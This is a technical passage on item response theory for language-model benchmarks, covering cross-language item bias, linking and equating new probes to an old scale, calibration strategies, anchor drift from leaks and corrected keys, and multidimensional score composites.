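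Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. For MGSM, that left 187 items to test. On average, 48.3% of these shifted significantly relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. If none of the MGSM anchors had DIF, the average over all 250 problems would be about 36%. On Global MMLU, an average of 31.8% of the tested items shifted significantly, ranging from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili.

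The shifts are large, with an average absolute change in difficulty of 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Among the flagged items, the chance of passing changed by about 38 percentage points for a model whose trait level equals the item's difficulty. The exact rates are less certain because the same answers were used both to choose the anchors and to test the items. Items at the top or bottom of the difficulty order also have less room to change rank, so the rule for choosing anchors may favour them, and their difficulties are the hardest to estimate.

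Discrimination is far less stable across languages than difficulty. Dhar and colleagues measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.09 for 11 unrelated rankings. In the 2PL fits to MGSM, W was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.18 for discrimination. Estimation error does not seem to explain the low value for discrimination, because estimates from two random halves of the cohort correlated at 0.61 on average within one language, compared with 0.10 between languages. A team that translates a probe should therefore calibrate the translation as a new item rather than reuse the original parameters, especially the discrimination.

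Difficulty rankings can be consistent across languages even when many items show DIF. Science subjects had the most consistent rankings, yet the STEM part of Global MMLU had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities.

### Effects on a total score

*Differential Item Functioning and Differential Test Functioning*, a note on Rasch measurement, warns that item-by-item results leave it unclear how the effects add up over the whole test. Suppose a battery has 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, and the difficulty of 40 of them shifts by 0.6 for the focal group. If 20 become harder and 20 become easier, a focal model at θ = 0 still passes 50 items on average. If all 40 become harder, it passes an average of 44, and its estimated trait level falls to −0.23, a bias larger than the estimate's standard error of 0.20.

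Shifts that cancel at one trait level may not cancel at another. Suppose 20 easy items (b = −2) become harder by 0.6 for the focal group and 20 hard items (b = 2) become easier by the same amount. The expected score of a focal model at θ = 0 does not change. At θ = −2 it falls by 2.6 passes, because the model still fails almost all the hard items, and at θ = 2 it rises by 2.6. Shifts that cancel over the whole battery may also fail to cancel in an adaptive test, which might give a model mostly items that shifted in one direction.

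The percentages for MMLU and the translated benchmarks omit the direction of the shifts, so they cannot show whether a family's or a language's total score is too high or too low. Summing the signed deltas would not show this either, because matching models on the total score absorbs the average shift and leaves deltas that roughly cancel. In the battery with 40 harder items, this matching makes the focal group look 0.23 weaker, so the 40 items appear only 0.37 harder and the other 60 appear 0.23 easier. The corresponding deltas are about 0.9 and 0.6, so every item falls in class A. Purification by class would remove no items, although the focal group has lost almost six points.

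## Placing new items on the old scale

A team that adds probes calibrates them on the models available today, so the probes' difficulties are on the new cohort's scale. A new probe with a difficulty of 0.6 may therefore be much harder or much easier than an old item with the same difficulty value. The team has to link the two scales before it can compare the new probe with the old item.

### Linking and equating

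Linking covers every method of relating results from two sets of items. Equating is the strictest kind and aims to make scores interchangeable. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that after equating, a tester can use a converted score from one test in place of a score from the other for any purpose. Testers equate alternate forms, which are versions of one exam written to the same specification that unintentionally differ slightly in difficulty. Cook and Eignor (1991) warn in *IRT Equating Methods* that no equating procedure, including those based on IRT, works for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability.

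Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, studied what happens when two tests cannot be equated. Their work starts from five requirements, which *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique from the Rasch school, lists:

- Both tests measure the same construct, meaning the same trait or the same mixture of traits.
- Both tests are equally reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers and not from chance.
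- The conversion is symmetric, so converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
- The conversion is equitable, so no test taker has a reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion is population invariant, so it comes out the same whichever group of test takers the analyst computes it from.

Moses adds that both tests need the same measurement conditions, such as instructions, timing and scoring. For language models, these would include the prompt format, the tools a model can use and the judge that grades its answers.

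Ordinary regression can't be used to link the scales because it doesn't meet the symmetry requirement. Suppose scores on two batteries both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and correlate at 0.8. For a model that scored 70 on the first battery, regression predicts a score of 66 on the second. But for a model that scored 66 on the second, it predicts 62.8 on the first. Each regression gives the best prediction in its own direction, but the two don't form a single conversion table.

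### Lord's objection

In 1977 Lord defined two scores as equated only if it is "a matter of indifference" to every test taker which test to take. He argued that testers can hardly ever meet this equity requirement exactly. Cook and Eignor explain his argument that when two tests differ in difficulty, scores on the easier test bunch up near the maximum for strong test takers, and scores on the harder test bunch up near the minimum for weak ones. The relation between the two expected scores is therefore a curve, and the tests are unlikely to be equally reliable for every group.

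The same problem affects trait estimates. Suppose an old battery has 100 items with b = −1, a new one has 100 items with b = 1, and every item has a = 1. A team restricts access to any model whose estimated hacking ability is above 1.3. For a model whose true θ is 1.0, the standard error is 0.31 on the old battery and 0.20 on the new one. Its estimate exceeds the limit by chance about 17% of the time on the old battery and about 7% on the new one. Its developer would therefore prefer the new battery, even though both give correct estimates on average.

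Under Lord's theorem of 1980, observed scores, such as numbers of passes, can be equated only if both tests are perfectly reliable or if they are strictly parallel, meaning that they behave identically for every test taker. Van der Linden (2009), in *Local Observed-Score Equating*, calls the result "rather sobering", because perfect reliability is impossible and parallel tests do not need equating.

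Ten years later, van der Linden (2019) reported in *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* that Lord's proof contains an incorrect statistical assumption. The theorem still holds because scores are discrete. A battery of 10 items has 11 possible scores and a battery of 20 has 21, so no conversion of the first set of scores can reproduce the distribution of the second. Van der Linden also found that if the problem is relaxed in an obvious way, any two tests that measure the same ability can be equated. His own method, local equating, uses a different conversion at each ability level. Moses objects that this probably violates population invariance, and that two test takers with the same answers should get the same score. Dorans (2013) likewise defends the requirements that van der Linden would drop, arguing that they are useful in practice and that testers can check them.

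Both sides agree that the tests must measure the same thing. They disagree mostly about how much imprecision testers should accept. Moses treats the requirements as goals that real tests meet only roughly.

### What an addition breaks

Adding harder probes of the same trait changes a battery's reliability but not the construct it measures. Doubling a battery with a reliability of 0.80 by adding similar items raises the reliability to 0.89. If the added items are harder, precision improves mostly for strong models. Equity then fails as well, as in the access limit example. The team can still put both batteries on one θ scale, but it has to report each model's own standard error instead of treating the scores as interchangeable.

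Adding probes of a different trait breaks the first requirement, and population invariance usually fails with it. American colleges use a table to convert scores between two admissions tests, the ACT and the SAT. Moses reports that the conversion differs between women and men. Much of the difference arises because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total in that comparison. A battery whose share of hacking requests rises from one-quarter to one-half would have the same problem if developers differ in how their models handle hacking.

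Dorans and Holland measure how much score conversions differ between groups by comparing each group's conversion with the overall one. Suppose a pass rate of 60% on the old battery converts to 52% on the new one for open-weight models, 46% for closed models and 49% for both together. If the two groups are equally large, the root-mean-square difference from the overall conversion is 3 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the scores, say 10 points, gives 0.3.

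Scaling a battery that grows harder is closest to vertical scaling, which puts exams for successive school grades on one scale. On many vertical scales from the 1980s, the spread of scores shrank from grade to grade, as though weaker pupils were catching up. Nobody established the cause, but Moses lists joint maximum likelihood and tests that measured several traits among the possible causes. If language models seem to converge as a battery grows, the team should rule out the scaling method as the cause before believing the trend.

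If a team reports θ, it only needs to put all item parameters on one scale. If it has to report pass rates, it can use the conversion Cook and Eignor describe, which goes from the new items to the old ones through θ. For example, a model that passes 38 of 100 new items, each with b = 1, has a θ of 0.51 and would pass about 82 of 100 old items, each with b = −1. The conversion strictly applies only to expected scores. Testers also use it for observed scores because the results look reasonable, although this use has no theoretical justification.

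### Common items and common models

Two calibrations can be linked only through something they share. In a common-item design, different groups of models answer the same anchor items. In a common-model design, the same models answer both the old and the new items.

When the test takers are people, linking through common items is usually more practical than giving the same people both tests. Someone who takes two long exams gets tired and may learn from the first one. Cook and Eignor doubted that the SAT could routinely recruit students to sit two forms, even for money. Language models don't have these problems. A team can run each item in a fresh session, so the model carries nothing over from one item to the next.

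A developer may retire a closed model, and then nobody can run it on new probes. The response matrix of a growing battery therefore has an empty block for retired models on new items. Only the old items determine where retired models sit on the scale. This is a good reason to try a new probe on closed models while they are still available.

When the same models answer both the old and new items, each model has one θ estimate on each scale. The team can line up the two sets of estimates by matching their means and standard deviations, but measurement error distorts the result. Suppose the true trait levels have a standard deviation of 1 on both scales, and the standard error of θ is 0.3 on the old items and 0.6 on a short set of new ones. The maximum-likelihood estimates then have standard deviations of about 1.04 and 1.17, a ratio of 0.90, even though the two scales have the same unit. It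 is safer to estimate the new item parameters directly from the answers, as fixed-parameter calibration does.

The team can also use the common models to check whether the old and new items measure the same construct, by correlating the models' scores on the two sets. This check is needed because an analyst can match the means and standard deviations of any two sets of numbers, even random ones. Moses cites a recommended minimum correlation of 0.866 for tests that are similar but not identical. At that value, knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other, because √(1 − 0.866²) = 0.5. The correlation can fall below this minimum because the scores are unreliable, even when both sets measure the same trait. For example, if the old items have a reliability of 0.9 and a few new probes have a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation is at most √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.79.

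The usual advice for common-item linking is to use at least 20 anchor items or 20% of the test, with content and average difficulty similar to those of the whole test. An evaluation team can often far exceed this minimum by keeping the entire old battery as the anchor. Leaked anchors can distort the link because items that models have seen in training no longer have their old difficulty.

### Finding the linking constants

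Let b be an anchor's difficulty in the new calibration and b* its difficulty on the old scale. If invariance holds, the two are related by

b* = Ab + B

for every anchor, with the same A and B. Taking the mean of both sides over the anchors gives

mean(b*) = A × mean(b) + B

Adding B to every difficulty does not change their spread, and multiplying by A changes it in proportion, so

SD(b*) = A × SD(b)

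Solving these two equations gives the mean/sigma method:

A = SD(b*) / SD(b)

B = mean(b*) − A × mean(b)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 in a new calibration. The old values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.816, and the new ones have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.408. So A = 0.816/0.408 = 2, and B = 0 − 2 × (−0.4) = 0.8.

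A new probe has b = 0.6 and a = 1.6 in the same calibration. On the old scale, its difficulty is 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0. Its discrimination is 1.6/2 = 0.8, because discriminations are divided by A. The same constants convert the new cohort's mean ability from 0 to 0.8 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2. The new models are therefore stronger on average than the old cohort, and their abilities are twice as spread out.

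The gaps between the anchors have halved, which would be evidence against the 1PL, since that model allows only a shift.

The mean/sigma method is simple but sensitive to errors in individual anchors. If estimation error puts the third anchor at 0.7 instead of 0.1, A falls to 1.22 and B to 0.24, and the new probe gets a difficulty of 0.98 instead of 2.0. An error of 0.6 is not unusual, since the standard error for a hard item calibrated on 100 unrelated models is about that large. With more anchors, one bad estimate has less effect.

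### Matching curves instead of difficulties

The mean/sigma method does not use discrimination and weights all difficulties equally. An item that 99 of 100 models pass may get a = 1 and b = −4.6 in one calibration, and a = 0.2 and b = −23 in another. The difficulties are 18 units apart, but the two curves never differ by more than two percentage points between θ = −1 and θ = 1. The change therefore has little effect on methods that compare curves, but it will produce absurd linking constants in methods that compare difficulties.

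Haebara's method therefore chooses the A and B that bring the anchors' curves as close together as possible. It minimizes

Σᵢ ∫ [Pᵢ(θ) − Pᵢ*(θ)]² h(θ) dθ

Pᵢ is the curve of anchor i from the old calibration, and Pᵢ* is its curve from the new calibration after conversion with A and B. The weight h(θ) makes trait levels count more where there are more models. The method of Stocking and Lord adds up the anchors' curves before comparing them:

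∫ [Σᵢ Pᵢ(θ) − Σᵢ Pᵢ*(θ)]² h(θ) dθ

The sum of the curves is the expected number of anchors a model passes, so the Stocking–Lord method matches total scores. Opposite errors can cancel in this sum. If one converted curve is five points too high at some θ and another is five points too low, the Stocking–Lord criterion is zero there, while Haebara's includes both errors.

Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) compared five linking methods in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*. They simulated groups of 25 to 1,000 test takers and linked three test forms through anchors that made up 5% to 25% of each form. The table shows how well four of the methods recovered the true trait levels. The mean/mean method calculates A from the anchors' average discriminations rather than from the spread of their difficulties.

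| Method | Root-mean-square error of θ | Correlation with true θ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean/sigma | 23.06 | 0.81 |
| Mean/mean | 7.06 | 0.80 |
| Stocking–Lord | 3.09 | 0.87 |
| Haebara | 1.20 | 0.88 |

An error of 23 on a scale whose standard deviation is about 1 means that some links failed completely. These failures come mainly from small samples. With 500 test takers, the error averaged over all the methods was only 0.56. Some simulated forms also had only one anchor. Weber and colleagues call the effect of the method rather minor, which is fair for the correlations but not for the errors. For a cohort of 100 language models, the curve methods are the safer choice.

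### Three calibration strategies

The team needs linking constants only when it calibrates the new data separately. Two other strategies put new items on the old scale without them.

In separate calibration, the team gives the anchors and the new probes to current models and fits an item response model to those answers alone. It then computes A and B from the anchors and converts the new estimates to the old scale. Old item parameters and scores stay the same. Every anchor has two sets of parameters, so the team can plot them against each other and find anchors that lie off the line.

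In concurrent calibration, the team combines all the answers it has collected into one matrix, leaves the missing cells empty and fits the whole matrix at once. The shared items and models link the data, so old and new items end up on one scale. Each cohort needs its own mean and standard deviation in the fit, since a single normal distribution would poorly describe a mixture of weak old models and strong new ones. If invariance holds, concurrent calibration makes the fullest use of the data. But it changes the old parameters. An anchor with a difficulty of 0 in the old data and 0.3 in the new ends up near 0.15 if both cohorts carry equal information. The trait estimates of old models then change too, even though their answers have not, and the team has to reissue every score it has published.

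In fixed-parameter calibration, the team also gives current models the old items and the new probes, but it holds the old item parameters at their earlier values. The old items place each model on the old scale, and the team estimates only the new probes' parameters and the cohort's trait distribution. Suppose the old items place one group of models at θ = 1 and another at θ = 3, and the groups pass a new probe 31% and 69% of the time. The log-odds of passing are −0.8 and 0.8. They rise by 1.6 over two units of θ, so a = 0.8, and they cross zero halfway, so b = 2.0. The mean/sigma example gave the same values, but here the team gets them without A or B.

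The software must estimate the cohort's mean and standard deviation. Fixing them at 0 and 1 for a stronger cohort lowers the models' estimated trait levels and makes the new probes look easier than they are.

| Strategy | Answers in the new fit | Old item parameters | Old models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Current models only | Kept | Unchanged |
| Concurrent | All models | Estimated again | Recomputed |
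| Fixed-parameter | Current models only | Held fixed | Unchanged |

Fixed-parameter calibration suits a battery with published scores because it holds the old item parameters fixed, but this keeps the scores stable even if those parameters are no longer right. Errors in the old parameters pass into the new ones, and forcing the probes onto the old dimension can hide a new one. A separate calibration on the same answers shows which anchor items' parameters have changed, and it requires no further model runs.

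Errors also build up when a team adds probes repeatedly and links each addition only to the one before. If every link overstates A by 5%, four links overstate the unit of the scale by 22%. Wiberg compared linkage plans in *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating* and found that direct links always had the smallest errors and the longest chain always had the largest. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's makers linked each new form to four old ones, which made it easier to spot a faulty link. An evaluation team can do something similar by keeping items from several earlier versions in every run.

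### Fixed parameters on growing benchmark suites

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied fixed-parameter calibration to language models. They treat evaluation as a sequence of datasets, each added to a suite that already has a scale. Their item response model is a 2PL with several traits.

The researchers first calibrate the first dataset on a set of reference models. An algorithm then clusters items with similar parameters and picks the most representative item from each cluster as an anchor. For each new dataset, the researchers estimate its item parameters while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed, then choose new anchors in the same way. To evaluate a new model, they run it only on the accumulated anchors, estimate its traits and predict its accuracy on the full datasets.

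They tested this on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating each subject as a dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted accuracy was off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not grow as the suite got longer. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and full results. Random sampling takes the average accuracy on randomly chosen questions from the new dataset.

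| Suite and anchors per dataset | Random sampling | Concurrent | Fixed-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU, 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU, 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last two columns show that fixing the old parameters is almost as accurate as estimating everything again. The advantage over random sampling is clear on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but on MMLU it appears only with 10 anchors. The correlations of 0.98 are unsurprising because some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so 100 anchors cover the whole test in those subjects.

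Habba and colleagues also count fewer evaluations as an advantage of fixed parameters, because their version of concurrent calibration reruns models on all the accumulated anchors at every step. A team that has stored its models' answers can recalibrate without rerunning any model, so its main benefit from fixed parameters is that old scores don't change.

Prediction error rose substantially when the researchers chose the most discriminating items as anchors instead of selecting anchors by clustering. The most discriminating items came from a narrow region of the scale, whereas the clusters covered the full range of difficulty and discrimination. Weber and colleagues recommend highly discriminating anchors, but the two results are compatible because the anchors in their simulation had randomly drawn difficulties and so were not confined to one region. Choosing the items with the highest estimated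 discrimination also favours those whose discrimination the calibration overestimated. A team should first spread its anchors over the difficulty range, then prefer discriminating items within each part of it.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 25 reference models gave unstable results, and predictions became reliable only with roughly 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, possibly because its subjects resemble one another more than the leaderboard's six datasets do.

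Predicting accuracy is a weak test of a link because the accumulated anchors include 100 questions from the dataset on which the method predicts accuracy. A model's answers to those questions would give a fair estimate even if the link to the older datasets were poor. For a model with 80% accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions is off by about 3 points on average. The study also does not report how far the new items' estimated difficulties were from their true positions on the old scale, which a team would need to know before scoring models on different subsets of items.

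Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, so they did not test the effects of changes over time. As a battery grows, it is used to test new models that are stronger than the reference models, and its older items have had more time to leak into training data. A stricter test would add the datasets in order of release and calibrate each one only on models that existed at the time.

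## When anchor items or linking models change

Linking two scales requires that the anchor items keep their parameters from one occasion to the next in a common-item design, or that the models keep their trait levels in a common-model design. Drift is a change over time in an item's parameters that remains after both calibrations are on one scale. It is differential item functioning with the date as the grouping variable, so the same tests can detect it.

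The three anchors in the mean/sigma example had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 in the new calibration, which gave A = 2 and B = 0.8. Suppose the third question leaked into training data, and its new difficulty is estimated at −0.4 instead of 0.1. The mean of the new difficulties falls from −0.4 to −0.567. If the team holds A at 2, B rises to 2 × 0.567 = 1.13. Every new model's θ and every new probe's difficulty are then a third of a unit too high on the old scale.

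With A fixed, the error in B equals the average drift of the anchors. One of the three anchors leaked and became one unit easier on the old scale, so the error is a third of a unit. Among 100 anchors, one such leak would shift the scale by 0.01, and ten would shift it by 0.1. Recomputing A makes the error larger here because the leak also narrows the spread of the new difficulties. The mean/sigma method then gives A = 3.46 and B = 1.96, which places the probe at 4.0 when it should be at 2.0.

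### Leaked and outdated items

A leak may reach only some of the models in a cohort. If a share m of the models at every trait level has memorised the answer, and the others still follow the old curve, the pass rate becomes

m + (1 − m)P(θ)

If a fraction m of models at every ability level have memorised an item's answer, its pass rate follows the 3PL formula with a floor of m. If m is one third, the pass rate at θ = b rises from 50% to 67%, while the pass rate of very strong models hardly changes. A 2PL has no floor, so the leak lowers the item's estimated difficulty and usually its estimated discrimination. If strong models are more likely than weak ones to have seen the question, the estimated discrimination can rise instead.

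An item can also become easier without leaking. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of school achievement. NAEP used the question four times between 1978 and 1988, and it became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science. A question about a recent event could likewise become easier for language models trained on newer text. Other questions may become harder as their content becomes dated.

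### Corrected answer keys

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer key, and others have no single best answer. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for both kinds using 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions. They used a four-parameter model, which extends the 3PL with a ceiling on the pass rate of very strong models. After estimating the models' abilities, they fitted each item once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do, as expected if the key were wrong.

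The falling curve fitted better for 874 items. To check these flags, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models. By this check, 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that were not ambiguous were mislabelled. The check is not fully independent of the flags, because both rely on strong models disagreeing with the key. A hard question with a tempting wrong option can also produce a falling curve, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to relabel it. The audit also needs a fairly large cohort of models, since precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with all the models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

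Correcting an anchor's answer key changes the item's parameters, even though its wording stays the same. With two answer options, the correction reverses every score, so under the 2PL the difficulty stays the same and the discrimination changes sign. With four options, the new parameters cannot be calculated from the old ones, because a failure does not show which of the other options the model chose.

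If the team uses the corrected key for new models but keeps the anchor's old parameters, strong models will pass an item that used to look hard, which raises B just as a leak does. The team should instead rescore the old cohort's stored answers with the corrected key and re-estimate that anchor's parameters, holding the other anchors fixed. This also changes the old trait estimates slightly, because they were partly based on the wrong key. If the team stored only passes and failures on a four-option question, it can't rescore them and has to drop the anchor or run the old models again.

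One wrong answer key can affect several anchor items. Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks that reuse its questions. Correcting GSM8K does not fix the copied questions.

Wrong keys can also help detect leaks. On flagged items from benchmarks of preferred answers, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have learned the key from its training data, or it may have picked up the same labelling habits elsewhere. The cause remains unknown because the developer has not released the training data.

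### New judges, prompts and contexts

A new judge can shift every anchor item at once. If the team has stored the full responses, it can have the new judge regrade them, so that any difference in grades comes from the judge alone. A new prompt template changes the responses themselves, so the team has to run some models with both templates. The same applies to a move to new infrastructure, such as the one made by the AI evaluation organisation METR.

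The position of an item can matter as much as its wording. *Equating Tests. Part 2* explains that a question whose difficulty changes when it moves from the start of a test to the end no longer counts as the same item. The best-known case is the 1986 NAEP reading test. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) report that scores had fallen substantially since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds and risen slightly among 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that test publishers and state testing offices told NAEP officials they had not seen similar declines.

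Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out the changes to the test, or estimate their effect from the existing data. NAEP therefore gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988. Pupils sampled in the same year should be equally good readers on average, so a gap in scores between the two versions measures the effect of the changes.

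Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) reported the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. They found only a slight decline from 1984 to 1986 and a return to the 1984 level in 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). They concluded that the large drop probably occurred because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes the drop partly to changes in item order and context.

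Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that an outside panel had also blamed the test. The panel pointed out that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, held that the decline was real and suggested that a move away from phonics had hurt weak readers. The recovery by 1988 counts against her explanation, since teaching methods are unlikely to have changed back within two years.

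The 1990 report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new items to measure long-range trends only after those items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

*Context Effects* explains that NAEP now regards item parameters as "context-bound". NAEP keeps items in fixed blocks and uses identical forms and timing for the items that measure change. A language-model battery avoids order effects if it runs each question in a fresh session, but it needs fixed blocks too if it puts several questions into a single prompt.

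When NAEP has to change its test, it runs the old and new versions side by side. NCES's *Scale Linking and Transformation to the Reporting Metric* describes how analysts did this in 2017, when NAEP moved from paper to digital tests. They first linked the 2017 paper test to the 2015 one through shared questions. Then they aligned the 2017 paper and digital results, using random samples of pupils from the same schools. With language models, the second step is easier because the same model can take both versions.

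### Linking models that change

A provider can update a closed model without changing its name. Suppose a team uses 20 closed models to link new probes to the old scale. It reuses the models' trait levels from last year's runs and tests them only on the new probes. If five of the models have since improved by 0.8 each, the average improvement across the 20 is 0.2. The team attributes the extra passes to easier probes and estimates the probes' difficulties 0.2 too low on the old scale. A later model that answers only these probes then gets a θ that is 0.2 too low, so the team underestimates progress, which is the opposite of the error that leaked anchors cause.

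Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether stored answers can reveal such changes. They reran 16 endpoints, the services through which providers offer their models, on 500 preselected items each and matched each endpoint to the model with the most similar stored results. The method identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. It did not distinguish between two catalogue entries, which was probably correct because their results differed less from each other than either entry's results differed between runs.

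One endpoint had apparently changed. Its results on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. That difference would be much weaker evidence of a change if the baseline were 25%, the median endpoint's figure for TruthfulQA between repeated runs. TruthfulQA items were graded by whether a similarity score reached a threshold. On Do-Not-Answer, a refusal benchmark that a classifier grades, the median endpoint's results differed on only 2.8% of items.

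The experiment also does not show how often the method would detect a small update, since telling different models apart is easier than telling two versions of one model apart. Not every detected change damages a link. In 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, the two models' trait levels were too similar for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark, yet their results differed on a median of 1,052 items. If an update changes a model's answers in this way but leaves its θ the same, it does little damage to the link.

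A team can avoid relying on last year's trait levels by running the old items and the new probes on each linking model in the same week. Any change in the model since last year then no longer matters, but the link depends on the old items again. Downloaded open-weight models can help check those items. Their weights stay fixed, so they cannot learn a leaked answer. If their pass rate on an anchor shifts by more than it normally does between runs, the cause must be the prompt, the judge or the software. As new probes get harder, though, these older models fail most of them and become less useful for calibration.

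### Displacement, robust linking and removal

*How much item drift is too much?* defines displacement as the difference between an anchor's fixed difficulty and its difficulty when estimated freely from the new data. Analysts plot the displacements and commonly stop using items with large ones as anchors. In the three-anchor example, with A = 2 and B = 1.13, the new difficulties convert to −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. The displacements from the fixed difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 are +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67, so the two unchanged anchors appear to have become harder. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* traces this artefact to software that centres the difficulties, which forces the displacements to sum to zero.

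Robust linking can use the median, as some DIF methods do. With A = 2, the three anchors give separate estimates for B of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8. The median, 0.8, is correct here, but it would be wrong if two of the three anchors had leaked. The robust z statistic also uses the median to flag individual anchors. It subtracts the median shift from each anchor's shift and divides the result by 0.74 times the interquartile range of the shifts.

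The choice of method can affect scores. *Finding Stability* (2022), a report from the American testing organisation ACT, cites a study in which four methods flagged different items and gave students noticeably different scores. In simulations with three test occasions, *A comparison of linking methods for longitudinal designs with the 2PL model* (2025) found that concurrent calibration was the most accurate when there was no drift. When drift was uniform, Haberman's joint method, which estimates the linking constants for all occasions together, had the smallest errors.

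Removing drifted anchors can leave an anchor set that no longer resembles the whole test. Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items on Test Characteristic Curve*, raises this problem for tests with only a few items that allow partial credit, when those items drift and the analyst drops them. An AI battery has the same problem if the team removes leaked anchors and most of them are mathematics questions. The team should replace them with other mathematics questions that it has already calibrated on the old scale.

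### Drift shared by every anchor

If every anchor becomes easier by the same amount for new models, the answers look as they would if the models had improved by that amount, because the response curve depends on θ and b only through their difference. If all three anchors in the example had leaked and become one unit easier, their new difficulties would be −1.4, −0.9 and −0.4. They would still lie on a line with A = 2, and every displacement would be zero. But B would be 1.8 instead of 0.8, so the new cohort would appear one unit stronger than it is. Robust methods cannot correct this, because no anchor is an outlier.

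Detecting shared drift requires evidence from outside these anchors. Rerunning open-weight models can reveal that the judge has become more lenient, but not a leak that affects only newer models. To detect leaks, the team needs items it has never published. Suppose the old cohort averaged 0 on both public and private anchors, while the new cohort averages 1.8 on the public ones and 0.8 on the private ones. Progress on a single shared trait would raise both averages equally, so the extra unit on the public anchors is probably due to leaks, provided the two sets cover the same content.

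Readers cannot inspect private items, and testing a closed model on them sends the questions to its provider. NAEP wanted the public to see its questions and released about half of its first mathematics items after the 1972–73 assessment. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, explains that NAEP never reused a released item, so releasing an item ended its record over time. By the early 1980s, the shrinking pool of secure items was one of the main reasons for redesigning the assessment. An evaluation team that wants to publish examples can first calibrate a private replacement alongside each anchor it plans to release.

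## What the score measures after items are added

Adding items can change what a battery's score measures even if every anchor keeps its parameters. Suppose a team has a battery of coding tasks and adds tasks that depend mostly on using a web browser. If the team still reports one score, it will reflect browser skill as well as coding skill. The score is then a composite, a weighted mixture of traits, and the items determine the weights.

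### How items set the weights

For an item that draws on two traits, the log-odds of passing are a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d. *Using a Projection Method to Estimate Subscores from Tests with Multidimensional Structures* (Fang, 2008) describes two quantities that the psychometrician Mark Reckase introduced for such items. The first is the item's overall discrimination, √(a₁² + a₂²). Dividing a₁ and a₂ by the overall discrimination gives the second, the item's direction, which is the mixture of traits it measures best.

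An item with discriminations (1, 0.2) has an overall discrimination of 1.02 and a direction of (0.98, 0.20), which is 11 degrees from the axis of the first trait. The item cannot distinguish between models whose traits differ only at right angles to that direction. For example, models at (1, 0) and (0, 5) have the same chance of passing, because a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ is 1 for both.

In this formula, strength in one trait makes up for weakness in the other. Some models instead multiply a separate probability for each trait, so a test taker who cannot read a mathematics question fails it even if they are good at mathematics. Fang prefers the additive formula because it is easier to estimate, and cites research that found little practical difference between the two approaches, especially when the traits are correlated.

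If the analyst fits a single trait to items with different directions, the estimate follows what Wang called the reference composite in 1986. This is a straight line through the space of traits, and a model's score is approximately its position along the line. The line has the direction (w₁, w₂), with w₁² + w₂² = 1, that makes this sum over the items as large as possible:

Σᵢ (a₁ᵢw₁ + a₂ᵢw₂)²

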